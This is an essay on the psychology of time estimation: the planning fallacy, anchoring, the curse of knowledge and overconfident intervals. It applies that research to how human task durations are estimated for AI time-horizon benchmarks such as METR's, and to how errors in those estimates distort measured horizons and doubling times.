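A task author also differs from these students because the author predicts someone else's time. In their fifth study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 observers information about students who had a computer assignment to complete. Each observer saw one student's instructions, deadline and prediction. Some observers also saw the thoughts the student had written down while predicting, some saw how long similar assignments had taken the student, and some saw both.

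| | Students predicting for themselves | Observers |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 5.5 days | 8.5 days |
| Average actual time | 6.8 days | 6.8 days |
| Average bias | 1.3 days too short | 1.7 days too long |
| Average size of error | 1.8 days | 2.7 days |

The observers were biased in the opposite direction but were no more accurate. Their errors were larger on average, although that difference could be due to chance.

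Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's history, compared with 2% of the students themselves, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. But observers who saw only the student's own thoughts and plans still predicted 8.0 days, so access to the student's history explains little of the difference. The deadline may explain more, since observers predicted 5.1 days for a one-week deadline and 11.7 for a two-week one, perhaps because they assumed that students finish shortly before work is due. A benchmark task has no due date, so an estimator would lack this reason to expect a long time.

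People without a stake in the work can also be too optimistic. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018), a book on judgement-based prediction, describes an experiment in which teams predicted their total working time for building a Lego model. Teams of two took 55% longer than they predicted, and teams of four took 75% longer. Students from another university, who built nothing, also predicted the times. Teams of two took 45% longer than these students predicted, and teams of four took 140% longer. Despite their detachment, the students had overlooked how much time four people spend coordinating. An estimator who forgets how long it takes to set up an unfamiliar program makes the same kind of mistake.

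In another experiment in the book, people predicted how long they or an average person would take to build a computer stand, and the two kinds of prediction were equally biased and equally accurate. Several software studies found that developers predict their own work more accurately than other people's, and no more optimistically. So the planning fallacy isn't a good reason to expect task authors to underestimate durations, and the observers' pessimism in one student experiment doesn't show that task authors overestimate them.

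### Memory as the source of the error

Michael Roy, Nicholas Christenfeld and Craig McKenzie proposed a rival explanation in 2005. They argued that people do use past tasks to make predictions, but remember those tasks as shorter than they were. Someone who remembers a 50-minute job as taking 40 minutes, and so predicts 40 minutes for another job of the same length, will underestimate by a factor of 1.25 without being optimistic about the plan.

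In two experiments, Roy and Christenfeld (2007), *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, compared how people remember a task's duration with how they predict it. People made similar errors in both, and experience with the task and the delay before estimating affected both in the same way. People did not tend to underestimate tasks that were new to them. This counts against the explanation that underestimates come from optimistic planning, since people can also plan new tasks too optimistically.

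Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler, two of the three researchers behind the 1994 studies, published a reply to the memory account in the year it appeared. The 1994 results are already hard to reconcile with that account, because students made optimistic predictions even though they remembered finishing late. In a class survey, students said they had finished about two thirds of their past projects later than they expected. In the fourth study, students recalled typically finishing about one day before a deadline, but predicted that they would finish their next assignment about four days before its deadline.

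Both accounts may be right, but about different quantities. The students remembered when they had finished relative to a deadline, while Roy and Christenfeld asked how long a task had lasted, which is much closer to what a benchmark needs. If memory is the main problem, estimators can avoid it by looking up recorded times, as METR's could. Task authors who instead recall solving the task when they wrote it are more exposed, because the task is familiar and the duration comes from memory.

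### Short tasks and long ones

Errors also depend on the length of the task. In Roy and Christenfeld (2008), *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, the tasks lasted between 1 and 15 minutes. People tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate the longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. Karl von Vierordt had described the same pattern for remembered durations in 1868. Thomas, Newstead and Handley, in *Exploring the time prediction process*, found that people consistently overestimated the time for a short puzzle that involves moving three disks between pegs. People who had practised beforehand were more accurate.

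The two-minute boundary is not universal, because people judge "short" and "long" relative to the other tasks they have seen. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment in which people watched a circle on a screen and then held down a key for as long as the circle had appeared. When the intervals ranged from 494 to 847 milliseconds, people held the key too briefly for the longest one. A week later, the intervals ranged from 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and they held the key too long for the same 847-millisecond interval.

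People seem to pull their estimates towards the middle of the range, so they overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. Suppose an estimator moves every estimate a fifth of the way towards one hour on a logarithmic scale. A four-minute task then gets an estimate of about 7 minutes, and a 16-hour task gets about 9 hours. The 16-hour task has an actual-to-estimate ratio of 1.7 even though the estimator fully understood the task.

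An apparent effect of task length can also be a statistical artefact of sorting tasks by estimated or actual time. Experimenters avoid this by setting the size of the task themselves. In one experiment that did this, people predicted how long they would take to count stacks of paper, and were more optimistic about large stacks than small ones.

It is uncertain whether this holds for professional work lasting hours. Halkjelsvik and co-workers gave 94 IT professionals a real past project divided into ten pieces and asked how productive a hypothetical developer would be. They found no difference between the speeds people imagined for two pieces and for five, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. This is one of the few experiments in which professionals judged somebody else's working time, so the lack of an effect is more informative than another result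 with students and puzzles would be. However, METR's tasks vary in length far more than two pieces differ from five.

METR's timings of SWE-bench issues also showed the opposite pattern, with the short issues taking much longer than estimated. If the developers did make their shortest estimates too long, another factor, such as the contractors' unfamiliarity with the code, more than offset this.

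### How general the optimism is

Articles on the planning fallacy usually present underestimation as the normal case. *Backward planning*, for example, lists evidence of it from personal, academic and work-related tasks. In *From Origami to Software Development*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) reviewed studies of predicted working time from psychology, engineering and management. Their later book, however, summarises the review as finding no general tendency to predict too little or too much time. The average error was 20% to 30%. Software projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%, but developers' predictions for smaller tasks were unbiased or even too high.

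They suggest several reasons why people nevertheless believe predictions are usually optimistic. Laboratory tasks are short and contain few surprises, so experiments may miss some real optimism. Outside the laboratory, people tend to start jobs they think will be quick. Someone who correctly expects repainting the kitchen to take a week may decide not to do it, so nobody compares that prediction with an actual time. Large overruns are also more memorable than early finishes.

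The first of these reasons matters most for benchmark tasks. A task designed to challenge a professional for a day or more is likely to contain surprises, which makes it more like the projects than the laboratory tasks in the review. But it has a fixed goal and one worker, so it can't grow in many of the ways that projects do.

Estimated durations are probably off by more than 20% to 30% on average. Half of the seven-hour estimates at SiP missed by more than about a third, even though the developers knew the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen note that large errors occur mainly when people have little prior experience. METR's researchers have experience with this kind of work, but much less experience checking their predictions of how long it takes other people.

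Even when people try to be realistic, their predictions stay close to the best case. In one experiment, people predicted how long a task would take them, then predicted again assuming nothing would go wrong. A quarter gave the same answer both times, and most of the rest changed it only a little. Students who solved Sudoku puzzles on successive days tended to expect each new attempt to match or beat their best time so far. An author who adds up the time for each step of a known solution is also estimating something like a best case, since a person new to the task will try some approaches that don't work.

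### Experts predicting novices

An experiment that Pamela Hinds published in 1999 comes closest to the position of a task author. Novices learned to use a voicemail system, and people with different amounts of experience predicted how long the novices would take. According to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, the most experienced people were even more optimistic than the novices themselves. People with intermediate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they better remembered the difficulties of learning.

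Psychologists call this difficulty the curse of knowledge. People who know something find it hard to imagine not knowing it, and explicit warnings do little to help. Economists have described it with a weighted average, which for working times becomes:

predicted time = w × time with the knowledge + (1 − w) × time without it

The weight w ranges from 0, where the expert completely sets aside the extra knowledge, to 1, where the expert predicts as though everyone had it.

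Suppose a task's author knows where a fault is and could repair it in 30 minutes, while a skilled newcomer would need four hours. If the author predicts the newcomer's time by giving their own time a weight w of 0.25, the prediction is about 3.1 hours and the actual-to-estimate ratio is 1.3. With a w of 0.5, the prediction is 2.25 hours and the ratio is 1.8. If the newcomer needed only 40 minutes, a w of 0.5 would give a prediction of 35 minutes and a ratio of 1.14. The error should therefore be largest on tasks where the hard part is finding the answer, such as tracing an obscure fault, and small on tasks that take a long time even for someone who knows every step.

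METR's baseliners are experienced professionals who are new only to the particular task, so they are less like novices than the people learning voicemail were. Leaving out failed attempts also removes many of the people who would have taken longest, so the gap between author and baseliner is narrower than the gap between author and average professional. An estimator who has watched someone else's quality-assurance run has more evidence of what a first attempt is like.

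These differences probably make the error smaller, but they don't reverse it. The value of w for people who write benchmark tasks is unknown.

### Anchors

An anchor is a number that draws a person's estimate towards it, even if the number is uninformative. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report an experiment in which software professionals estimated the work for one task after reading what the customer expected, which they were told to disregard.

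| Customer's stated expectation | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 160 hours |
| 800 hours | 300 hours |
| 40 hours | 100 hours |
| 4 hours | 60 hours |

The highest median estimate was five times the lowest, although the work was identical. The implausible figure of four hours had a stronger effect than the more plausible 40. Jorge Aranda and Steve Easterbrook used a more tentative anchor in a 2005 experiment on software estimation. The customer in their experiment guessed two months, but admitted he had no experience with software projects and said he would wait for a better estimate. His guess still affected the participants' estimates.

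Estimators can also anchor on their own previous answer. Professionals gave a median estimate of 195 hours for a medium-sized task if they had just estimated a large one, and 95 hours for the same task if they had just estimated a small one. Some psychologists also explain the planning fallacy by anchoring. If people start from the duration of an earlier task and adjust too little, they will underestimate when the earlier task was shorter and overestimate when it was longer.

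The wording of the question can have a similar effect. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik asked some professionals how much effort a piece of work required, and others how much of it could be completed in a given number of hours. The second wording led to much lower effort estimates, and the researchers attribute this to anchoring. In one comparison, people given 20 hours expected to complete about 20% of a project, while people given 100 hours expected to complete about 50%, which implies that the second group expected to work at half the speed.

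In some experiments, the unit of time people use affects their estimates. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen had 74 professionals estimate two tasks, half of them in hours and half in working days. The estimates in days came to 88 hours for the smaller task and 335 for the larger, compared with 45 and 224 for the estimates in hours. The unit made almost no difference at SiP, where developers chose it themselves and knew the work, so it probably has less influence on people who have other information to rely on.

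Anchoring was also somewhat weaker in a field experiment than in laboratory studies. Researchers paid software companies for second opinions on a project's cost, and anchors in the project description still affected the companies' estimates. A statement that the work should take three weeks had the largest effect. Irrelevant text in a task description had a related effect in one experiment, raising the median estimate from 66 to 90 hours, but companies that received a longer version of the same specification gave about the same estimates as those that received the short one.

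Anchoring is the most studied cognitive bias in software engineering. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) found 65 relevant articles, 26 of which dealt with anchoring. The number of articles doesn't measure how large the effect is.

A benchmark estimator has much more useful anchors than a customer's guess. The time of a quality-assurance run is real evidence, and an estimator should start from it. But the estimator may then adjust too little for differences between the tester and a baseliner, or between tasks in the same family. Anchoring can raise or lower estimates, so it would bias a whole suite only if most of the anchors erred in the same direction. The time bands in SWE-bench Verified may also have influenced the developers by suggesting what range of times was normal.

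### The same task estimated twice

People also give different estimates for the same task at different times. In 2007, Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen had seven experienced software professionals estimate 60 tasks over three months, with six of the tasks appearing twice. A person's two estimates for the same task differed by 71% on average, and the correlation between the first and second estimates was 0.7.

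Those figures allow a rough estimate of the scatter from inconsistency alone. If the higher estimate is typically about 1.7 times the lower, and the two errors are independent, each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. About a third of estimates would then differ from the same person's average by more than a factor of 1.6. Seven-hour estimates at SiP had a total scatter of about 0.6, which also includes differences in how the work went. The groups and tasks differ, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but together they suggest that a good part of the scatter in any set of estimates could come from the estimator's mood, memory or previous task.

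With only seven people and six repeated tasks, the exact figure is uncertain, but a large inconsistency is plausible because nobody has a clear procedure for the last stage of an estimate. In *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen uses "magic step" to mean the move from understanding a problem to putting a number of hours on it, which he considers particularly poorly understood. One professional told Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen that he began with a feeling, which he could not explain, that a job would take 40 hours, and raised it to 60 because such feelings were usually too low.

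This result applies to benchmark estimators with few reservations, since they also use judgement to convert their understanding of a task into hours. Recorded times of similar tasks should reduce the inconsistency, because the estimator starts from the same evidence each time. The inconsistency still can't be detected from a single estimate by one researcher, because there is no second estimate from that person to compare it with.

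### Intervals that are too narrow

Estimators can express uncertainty by giving a range, such as "between two and eight hours, with 90% confidence". In experiments, people's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half of the time. When information technology professionals and students answered questions about the IT industry and about a university, the professionals' intervals contained the true value no more often than the students' did. The professionals' intervals were centred closer to the truth, but they were also narrower, which offset that advantage.

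In a 2004 paper, Magne Jørgensen, Karl Halvor Teigen and Kjetil Moløkken found strong overconfidence in real software projects as well. Professionals' intervals for the effort a project would need were generally much too narrow for the stated level of confidence. The researchers considered several possible causes, including the difficulty of interpreting a confidence level and working conditions that reward people for sounding sure.

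Suppose an estimator gives a central estimate of four hours and a range of two to eight, but such ranges contain the true duration only half the time. If the errors are log-normal and centred on four hours, a calibrated 90% interval would run from about 45 minutes to almost 22 hours.

People may be less overconfident when they predict how long someone else will take. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which developers were strongly overconfident about their own tasks, even with a record of their past errors available. Other developers who saw the same record judged the uncertainty much more realistically, but they needed that record, and a benchmark estimator rarely has one. METR's fit also takes a single number for each task, so for time horizons the main danger is that readers and the estimators themselves trust that number too much.

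### How each effect applies to benchmark estimates

The effects can't simply be added up, because researchers measured some in calendar days and others in minutes of work, and some bias estimates in opposite directions. The experiment on experts and novices is the best reason to expect estimated durations to be too low, because the experts' position most closely resembles the task author's. But it is only one line of evidence, and task authors are not as far ahead of skilled baseliners as expert voicemail users are of beginners. The evidence for scatter in the estimates is firmer, since anchoring and inconsistency both affected professionals who estimated software work. In the table, "too low" means that a person would take longer than estimated.

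| Effect | Expected error for a benchmark task | Do the experimental conditions hold? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning fallacy | None can be inferred | No: people predicted their own completion dates | Strong for calendar time; no general optimism in the review of working time |
| Observers' pessimism | Possibly too high | Partly: the estimator is an observer, but there is no deadline to go by | Weak: one student experiment, with contrary or null results elsewhere |
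| Memory of past durations | Too low if the author relies on memory | Partly: estimators can look up recorded times | Moderate for tasks of minutes; disputed as a general explanation |
| Task length | Short tasks too high, long tasks too low | Partly: a suite has a wide range of lengths, but the work is much longer | Moderate in the laboratory; no effect in an experiment with 94 professionals |
| Experts predicting novices | Too low, most of all where finding the answer is the hard part | Largely: the author knows the solution, but baseliners are skilled | Moderate: a close match, but few direct tests on working time |
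| Anchoring | Towards whatever number the estimator saw first | Largely: earlier times and estimates are in view, but they are informative | Strong in the laboratory; weaker in a field experiment |
| Inconsistency of repeated estimates | Scatter in both directions | Yes, though recorded times should reduce it | Moderate: professionals and realistic tasks, but a small sample |
| Overconfident intervals | No direction; stated ranges too narrow | Yes, where an estimator gives a range | Strong, in general experiments and in software projects |

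## Ways of improving estimates that have been tested

A method that reduces the scatter in estimates may not reduce their bias. For example, averaging several people's estimates leaves any bias they share, and correcting that bias requires measured times. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from commercial software projects, and very little comes from tasks like METR's.

### Averaging independent estimates

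The simplest method is to take the geometric mean of several people's estimates for each task, with each person estimating before seeing the others' figures, because people shift their estimates toward a number they have already seen. Menzies and colleagues write that much research has found the best estimates come from combining several sources, which can be experts or formal models.

Averaging several people's estimates helps less when they share the same errors. Suppose the errors in one person's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.7 on the natural log scale, so about a third of the estimates miss by more than a factor of two. If four people make independent errors of that size, about a third of their averages miss by more than a factor of 1.4. But if half of the variance comes from mistakes that everyone makes, such as overlooking the same obstacle, averaging four estimates lowers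 the factor only to about 1.7, and adding more estimators can't lower it below about 1.6.

At least one AI benchmark sets its task lengths this way. For *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests AI systems on long computer tasks, two annotators independently estimated a time range for each of 108 tasks, such as 10 to 30 minutes. The researchers took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints, so midpoints of 20 and 45 minutes give a length of 30 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 fully completed 24% of the tasks shorter than 45 minutes and none of those 163 minutes or longer, which suggests that the annotators could tell harder tasks from easier ones. But success would have fallen in the same way if both annotators had given half the correct time for every task.

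A horizon dataset could adopt averaging cheaply. Having two estimates per task would also show how much the estimators disagree.

### Group discussion and planning poker

In planning poker, each member of a group anonymously bids a completion time. If the bids are far apart, the group discusses the reasons and bids again, repeating this until everyone agrees. The method is popular in agile software development, but Menzies and colleagues found surprisingly few studies that assess it and cite only one. It is therefore uncertain whether the agreed figure is usually more accurate than the average of the first bids.

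Discussing estimates can correct errors that averaging them can't, because someone who has noticed that a program takes two hours to install can tell the estimators who missed it. But estimates made after a discussion are no longer independent, and pressure from colleagues can lower them, as it did at the Brazilian company that Matsubara et al. observed.

METR could average the first estimates and hold a discussion only where they differ by more than a factor of two. If it recorded the estimates from before and after each discussion, it could compare both with later baselines to see whether discussion had improved the estimates.

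Improving the estimates need not take much time. If three people each spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly 66 TH1.1 tasks that have estimated lengths, they would need about 50 hours in total, slightly more than six eight-hour baselines. An elaborate expert method described by Menzies and colleagues once required 40 people to attend three sessions of three hours, or 48 working days in total.

### Splitting a task into parts

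An estimator can also list the steps of a task, estimate each one and add up the results. If the errors in the steps are independent, they partly cancel. But the sum of typical times is too low, as SiP's one-hour tasks showed. Suppose a task has four steps that each have a median time of one hour, and about two thirds of people finish any given step in half an hour to two hours. If the times are log-normal and independent, the median for the whole task is about 4.75 hours, but someone who estimated every step's median correctly would get a total of four hours. Leaving a step off the list lowers the total further.

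METR split up the work in this way in its study of the NanoGPT speedrun. Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the hours of research, implementation and experimentation behind each improvement and added them up. METR had told it to allow for failed attempts, yet on six improvements its total was about 37% below the hours that the contributors remembered. One contributor recalled spending 40 hours on reading and experiments before submitting a fairly small change, for which the model estimated about 7 hours. These figures show that splitting did not prevent underestimation, but they don't show that it made the model less accurate, because METR did not compare them with undivided estimates.

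To check whether the size of the parts mattered, METR had the model estimate each contribution both as a whole and commit by commit (a commit is one saved set of changes). The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.88, so the finer split made little difference to which contributions looked largest. Some contributions had only one commit, and for those the comparison shows only how consistent the model was.

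Epoch AI, a research organisation, had language models estimate the human time needed for changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository. The models had to walk through the steps but then estimate the time for the whole task rather than add up the parts, so that they would not count shared work twice. Epoch AI had no measured times to check whether this helped.

Splitting tasks into steps has worked better for routine actions. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method called TaskSense, which divides work in a graphical interface into small mental steps and adds up their difficulty scores. The totals correlated strongly with the time people took. Clicking through a menu involves much the same steps every time, but a newcomer tracing an obscure fault does not know the steps in advance. Splitting is therefore least reliable on tasks that are hard because someone has to find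 the answer.

### Comparison with finished tasks

To estimate by analogy, a person finds a similar task of known length and adjusts for the differences. If a 400-line program took six hours and the new one should need 600 lines, scaling by size gives nine hours. *Impacts of Bad ESP (Early Size Predictions) on Software Effort Estimation* (Mathew, Menzies and Hihn, 2016) cites a study by Walkerden and Jeffery in which such scaling was more accurate than regression models. A follow-up by Kirsopp and others also found that scaling significantly improved predictions. But newer, more elaborate forms of analogy were among the methods that were no more accurate than Boehm's 2000 model in the experiments by Menzies and colleagues.

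All of these studies were about predicting the effort software projects take. Code size is a poor guide to how long benchmark tasks take, so an estimator would do better to match tasks by what the person doing them has to find out.

METR's estimators already drew on similar tasks, and METR could test how accurate this method is without paying for new baselines. For each task with a measured time, someone who had not seen that time would pick the most similar tasks and use their times to predict it. Comparing the predictions with the measured times would show the method's error, at least for tasks that people can finish.

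Estimators can also compare tasks with each other before estimating hours. *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested this on 16 software projects, using story points, a unitless measure of relative effort that teams assign to their planned work. Judging which of two items needed more effort was no easier for language models than predicting the points directly, but their predictions improved when the researchers gave them such comparisons as examples. The study scored the models against the teams' own estimates rather than measured working times, so it does not show that comparisons make estimates of hours more accurate. Comparisons alone also only rank tasks, so a dataset would still need some measured tasks to convert the ranking into hours.

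### Correcting estimates with measured times

If a dataset has both an estimate and a measured time for some of its tasks, an analyst can use them to correct the other estimates. The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithms:

log(measured time) = a + b × log(estimate)

The constant a measures the bias that is the same at every length, and b shows how the bias changes as estimates get longer. The analyst then puts each remaining estimate into the equation. Because the fit uses logarithms, the equation predicts the geometric mean, which is how METR defines a measured length.

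Suppose that baselined tasks with estimates of one hour typically take 1.5 hours, and those with estimates of four hours typically take 4.5. The line through these points is:

corrected time = 1.5 × (estimate)^0.79

The line corrects an estimate of two hours to 2.6 hours. Multiplying every estimate by the typical ratio, 1.3 here, is simpler and gives the same result. For a task estimated at 16 hours, though, the line shortens the estimate to 13.5 hours, while the multiplier lengthens it to 20.8. Both corrections fit the typical ratio of the baselined tasks, but those tasks are one to four hours long, so they can't show which correction is right at 16 hours.

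The correction therefore fails if the tasks without baselines lie beyond the range of measured times. METR has so few measured times for tasks of eight hours or more that a fitted line would rest on very little data where corrections matter most. The correction also fails if the tasks without baselines differ in kind from those with them, for instance because people tried them and failed. Even when it works, it removes bias but leaves most of the scatter in the estimates.

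A partial test is to fit the line to the shorter baselined tasks and check how well it predicts the longer ones. If extrapolating from two hours to eight fails, extrapolating from eight hours to thirty shouldn't be trusted either. The estimators would also have to judge the baselined tasks without knowing their measured times, because otherwise their errors on those tasks would understate their errors on the others.

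### Language models against recorded working times

A language model can estimate hundreds of tasks under identical conditions for very little money. The most useful test of its accuracy is in Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). Anthropic had Claude estimate how long people would need without AI to do the work in 100,000 conversations. To check such estimates, it used 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects that tracked their work in JIRA. Each task had a developer's estimate and a recorded working time.

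| Estimator | Rank correlation with recorded time | Correlation of the logarithms | Variance in log time explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, given ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 | 23% |

The rank correlation measures whether the estimates put the tasks in the right order. The correlation of the logarithms also depends on whether the differences between tasks are in proportion. The last column is the square of this correlation. Neither correlation detects a constant bias, because multiplying every estimate by five would leave both unchanged.

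Anthropic concluded that Claude's estimates were only slightly less informative than the developers'. That is a fair reading of the rank correlations, but the developers' estimates explain about twice as much of the variance in log time, and a horizon fit uses log time. The comparison was also uneven, because Claude saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code and how long similar tasks had taken. The developers may also have recorded hours close to their own estimates, as some probably did at SiP. On a benchmark, a model could read the full instructions and a reference solution, which should improve its estimates.

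The ten examples gave Claude finished tasks of known length to compare with, so this was also a small test of estimating by analogy with recorded times. The examples raised one correlation by 0.02 and lowered the other by 0.05. Examples chosen for their similarity to each task might work better.

Claude's estimates were also compressed, meaning they were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Overall, they were more often too long than the developers' estimates were. Stretching them to cover the same range as the recorded times would usually make them worse. In the fitted line above, the slope b equals the correlation between the log times and log estimates, multiplied by the spread of the log times and divided by the spread of the log estimates. Stretching is justified only if b exceeds 1. With a correlation of 0.46, the log times would have to be more than 2.2 times as spread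 out as the log estimates.

The prompt has to specify whose time the model should estimate. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), leading models' median estimates of their own task times were four to six times too long, closer to a person's pace than to their own. In *AgentTime* (2026), two newer models, Fable and Sol, estimated that a skilled professional would take three to four times as long as they would themselves. Small wording changes, such as "finish" for "complete", shifted the two models' estimates by only about 3% to 11%.

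### Why agreement between estimates is not enough

Estimates can be stable without being accurate. When Anthropic reworded its question about human time, Claude's two sets of answers had correlations of 0.89 to 0.93 with each other, about twice the correlation between its estimates and the recorded ticket times. Two estimates that share the same errors will agree even if those errors are large, so only comparison with measured times can reveal them.

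METR (2026) had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed, without AI, to do the work in coding sessions by seven METR staff. It compared the results with 34 human estimates, most of them by staff judging their own sessions. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and usually longer. The correlation between the logarithms of the two sets of estimates was 0.83, which METR notes is higher than the 0.67 for developers in Anthropic's test. This doesn't show that GPT-5 predicted working time better than the developers did, because only the developers' estimates were compared with recorded times.

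Epoch AI found even closer agreement when it had three models from different companies estimate how long 7,524 code changes took. The correlations between the models' estimates were 0.95 to 0.98, so they largely agreed on which changes took longer. They disagreed on the number of hours, and on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If a horizon dataset took all its task lengths from one of these models, the choice of model could change the measured horizon by a factor of two or more. Epoch AI used the median of the three estimates, which limits the effect of one extreme estimate but can't correct an error that all three models make.

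In the NanoGPT study, two estimates agree because METR adjusted one to the other. METR gives about 16 hours of work per 1% gain in speed for both its interviews and its model, but its detailed figures were further apart. The two contributors remembered spending 142 hours on six improvements worth 9.8% in total, or about 14 hours per 1%. The model's estimates across all the contributions came to about 10 hours per 1% before METR multiplied them by 1.58, the ratio of the contributors' hours to the model's on those six improvements, which gives about 16.

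So the contributors' memories partly determined the model's final figure. If both contributors had remembered only half the hours they worked, the interview figures and the corrected estimates would both be half the correct values, and they would agree just as well. One contributor also estimated that he spent around 500 hours over the year on background thinking and discussion, which he did not assign to any single record. Spread over his 18 records, that is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours for the six improvements.

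METR's adjustment also corrects many estimates using a small subset. The 95% confidence interval for the factor of 1.58 runs from 1.07 to 2.62, so the corrected figure could be from about 11 to 26 hours per 1%, even if the contributors remembered perfectly. METR applied the factor to the whole history of the contest, but the six improvements used to calculate it all came from the later stages. The early records mostly reused known techniques, and the model's estimates for that kind of work may be off by a different amount.

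### Inferring human times from AI results

Liu and colleagues predict human task times without asking anyone for an estimate. Like Nguyen and Fithian, they infer a difficulty score for each task from which AI systems solve it. They then fit a line relating that score to the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and use it to predict times on other benchmarks. On METR's tasks, the score explained 81% of the variance in log time, and each extra point of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time.

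They tested the predictions on Cybench, a set of security challenges from past competitions, where 92% fell within a factor of two of the recorded human times. Two language models that read the task descriptions, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently overestimated their times. Some of the apparent excess may arise because Cybench records the time to the first human solution, and the fastest of many competitors will usually beat a typical expert. Compared with developers' time bands on SWE-bench Verified, the two models' estimates spanned too narrow a range, as Claude's had on the JIRA tasks.

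This method is a poor source of task lengths for a horizon. If AI results determine a task's length, a task that is unusually hard for AI systems will count as long even if a person could do it quickly, and the horizon would partly measure AI performance against itself. Liu and colleagues found a doubling time of about six months and present it as independent support for METR's trend, but they took their time scale from METR's task lengths, so any errors in those lengths also affect their result. They also had to leave out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, because the difficulty scores for those tasks were unreliable. In a horizon suite, unsolved tasks would be the hardest ones, which are also the least likely to have a human baseline.

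## What happens to horizons when the estimated durations change

Bias in the estimated durations changes the horizons, but it changes the doubling time only if the size of the bias depends on task length. Random error in the estimates mainly flattens the fitted curve, which has little effect on most horizons but can inflate those of the strongest systems.

### Errors in one direction

Suppose the best system's true horizon rises from 4 hours to 32 hours in a year. That is three doublings, so the doubling time is four months. If every task's estimated duration is half its true duration, the measured horizon rises from 2 hours to 16 hours. That is also three doublings, so the doubling time is still four months.

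If the estimated durations are correct for tasks up to eight hours but half the true length for longer tasks, the starting horizon is still measured as 4 hours, but the horizon at the end of the year is measured as 16 hours instead of 32. That is two doublings in a year, so the doubling time appears to be six months. If the longer tasks were instead estimated at twice their true length, the horizon would appear to rise from 4 hours to 64, doubling every three months.

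This example assumes that each horizon depends only on tasks of about that length, but METR's fitted curve uses tasks on both sides of the boundary. A ten-hour task listed at five hours makes the system look worse at five-hour tasks, so even the 4-hour horizon would fall a little. If tasks were spread evenly over all lengths on a logarithmic scale, and the slope β stayed at 1, the curve would give a horizon of about 3.1 hours at the start of the year and 18.8 hours at the end. The apparent doubling time would then be about 4.6 months instead of six.

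The distortion also ends once the horizon is well past the boundary. A later rise from 32 hours to 256 would be measured as 16 to 128, still three doublings. An error of this kind therefore matters most as horizons move from lengths where most task times are measured to lengths where most are estimated. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4.8 hours and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later, at about 12. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, partly because long tasks more often have "guesstimated" times.

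Errors in the estimates affect the long-run trend much less. METR points out that its task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so even an error that grew with length would have little effect on the doubling time. That range contains just over 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily until the longest tasks were assigned half their true length, the measured trend would lose one of those doublings, and the doubling time would come out about 8% too long. In the one-year example, the lost doubling was one of only three. This is why Tom Cunningham's warning about the long tasks concerns the acceleration in 2025 and not the trend since 2019.

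A bias in the estimates would affect only tasks with estimated durations, so its effect on a system's horizon depends on how much weight those tasks have in the system's fit. Doubling all their lengths raises the horizon by about 7% if they have a tenth of the weight, and by about 41% if they have half. Their share of the weight grows as systems improve, so even a constant bias would affect the horizons of better systems more, which would look like a change in the rate of progress.

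### Random scatter

Random errors in the estimates give some tasks of different true lengths the same listed length. Some tasks listed at four hours actually take one, and an AI system often completes them, while it often fails at tasks listed at one hour that take four. Its success rate therefore seems to fall less steeply with task length than it really does, and the fitted β is too low.

For a system whose horizon falls in the middle of the suite's task durations, the errors roughly cancel at the 50% point, so the 50% horizon h barely changes. The 80% horizon still shrinks, because it equals h × (1/4)^(1/β) and the errors lower β. With h at one hour, lowering β from 1 to 0.8 cuts the 80% horizon from 15 minutes to less than 11.

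Errors in the estimated durations don't cancel out for a system whose horizon is close to the longest tasks in the suite. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are more likely to be too high than too low, which is another case of regression to the mean. The tasks with the longest estimates therefore tend to be easier than their listed lengths suggest, so the system's measured horizon is too long.

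More AI attempts at the same tasks would not fix an error in a task's listed length, since every attempt at that task uses the same length. Repeated attempts also add little information. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of cases where a system tried a task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time.

In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues tested the effect of random errors in task lengths by multiplying the lengths by random factors drawn from the baseline times. METR later described the effect on the results as minimal. Independent errors like these largely average out. If each of 20 tasks is off by a factor of about two in a random direction, their typical length is off by a factor of only about 1.2. But if an estimator has halved every length, the typical length is off by a factor of two, whether there are 20 tasks or 200. The test therefore shows that the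 trend is robust to random errors, but it can't detect a bias shared by all the estimators.

### How noisy METR's estimates are

In March 2026, METR published a note on how modelling choices affect its horizons, and said it was least certain about the noise in task lengths. For some tasks, a researcher had estimated the length before anyone completed a baseline. METR compared these estimates with the times of the people who later succeeded. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the measured length, while about 80% of single baselines were within a factor of three of the task's typical time.

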